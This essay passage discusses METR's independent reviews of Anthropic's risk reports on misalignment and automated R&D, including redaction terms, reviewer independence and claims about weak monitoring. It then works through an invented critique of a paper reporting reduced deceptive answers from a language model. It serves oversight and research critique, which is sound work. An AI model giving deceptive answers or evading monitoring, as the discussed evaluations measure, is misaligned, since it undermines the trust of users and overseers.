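AI companies keep much of their safety evidence secret, so outsiders can't criticize it. Anthropic has therefore invited METR to review its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. For a pilot review, Anthropic gave METR (2025) an unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal critique, and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions.

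In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

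METR agreed that the risk was low, but it assessed the argument for that conclusion separately. This made its response more useful than agreement alone, since it warned that if low capability keeps the risk low, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled blogger with only the public report could not have found this.

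Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but said that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. The words "far from adequate" show that a company with a veto may still allow severe criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so this was not the hardest test of the veto. Published reviews also reveal little about how a company uses this power, because a vetoed review never appears.

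The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, and this time it added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

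METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private views. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private report put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". This kind of criticism is limited because readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the reviewer.

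Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence from Anthropic in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the law would not let an accountant with comparable ties audit a company, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and may be so without noticing.

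METR's published reviews don't look especially gentle. After reviewing an earlier report on automated research, METR expected Anthropic to revise the text and published a second review that took the expected changes into account (METR, 2026). *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's willingness to revise is a sign that it acts on criticism, even though the revision didn't satisfy METR. But Gyges is right about the access. METR's record doesn't show what would happen if it told the public that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to use.

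### One criticism before and after

The rules for critics are easier to judge when applied to an actual comment, so here is an invented one. A company publishes a paper whose title says that a new training method "eliminates" deception in a language model. On 50 test prompts, the method cut the number of deceptive answers from 15 to 2. A critic drafts this comment:

> This is another company paper that "eliminates" deception, just in time for the product launch. They obviously tuned the method on their own 50-prompt test. None of this would stop a superintelligence anyway.

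To restate the paper's claim, the critic has to look up the numbers, and notices that the title claims more than they show. The remark about the launch is a guess about motive, so it goes. The last sentence demands a complete solution that the paper never offered, so it goes too. The critic then sends the authors the draft and says that it will appear in a week. They reply that they tuned the method on only 30 of the prompts, and send separate results for the other 20. The critic posts this version:

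> The paper reports that training cut deceptive answers from 15 to 2 on 50 test prompts. The authors tell me they used 30 of those prompts to tune the method. On the other 20, deceptive answers fell from 6 to 2. With so few prompts, the true rate after training could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent, compared with about 30 percent before. The method may well help, but the title shouldn't say that it "eliminates" deception. I'd ask the authors to report the results on those 20 prompts separately and test the method on a few hundred new ones.

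The second comment is more polite but also more damaging to the paper's claim. In the draft, the critic had accused the researchers of something they could truthfully deny, and their correction gave the critic better evidence than the accusation had.

The improvement took an afternoon's work and a week, during which people kept sharing the title. The critic also dropped the point about the launch, which might have been important. If the company's advertising cites the paper as proof that the product is honest, the critic can say so without guessing why anyone wrote the paper.

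Many readers who noticed the problem would not have spent an afternoon on it, but one of them might have asked, "Did you tune the method on any of these 50 prompts?" That question restates nothing, takes ten seconds to write and leaves all the work to the authors, as Achmiz's questions often did. An honest answer would have revealed the same 20 prompts.
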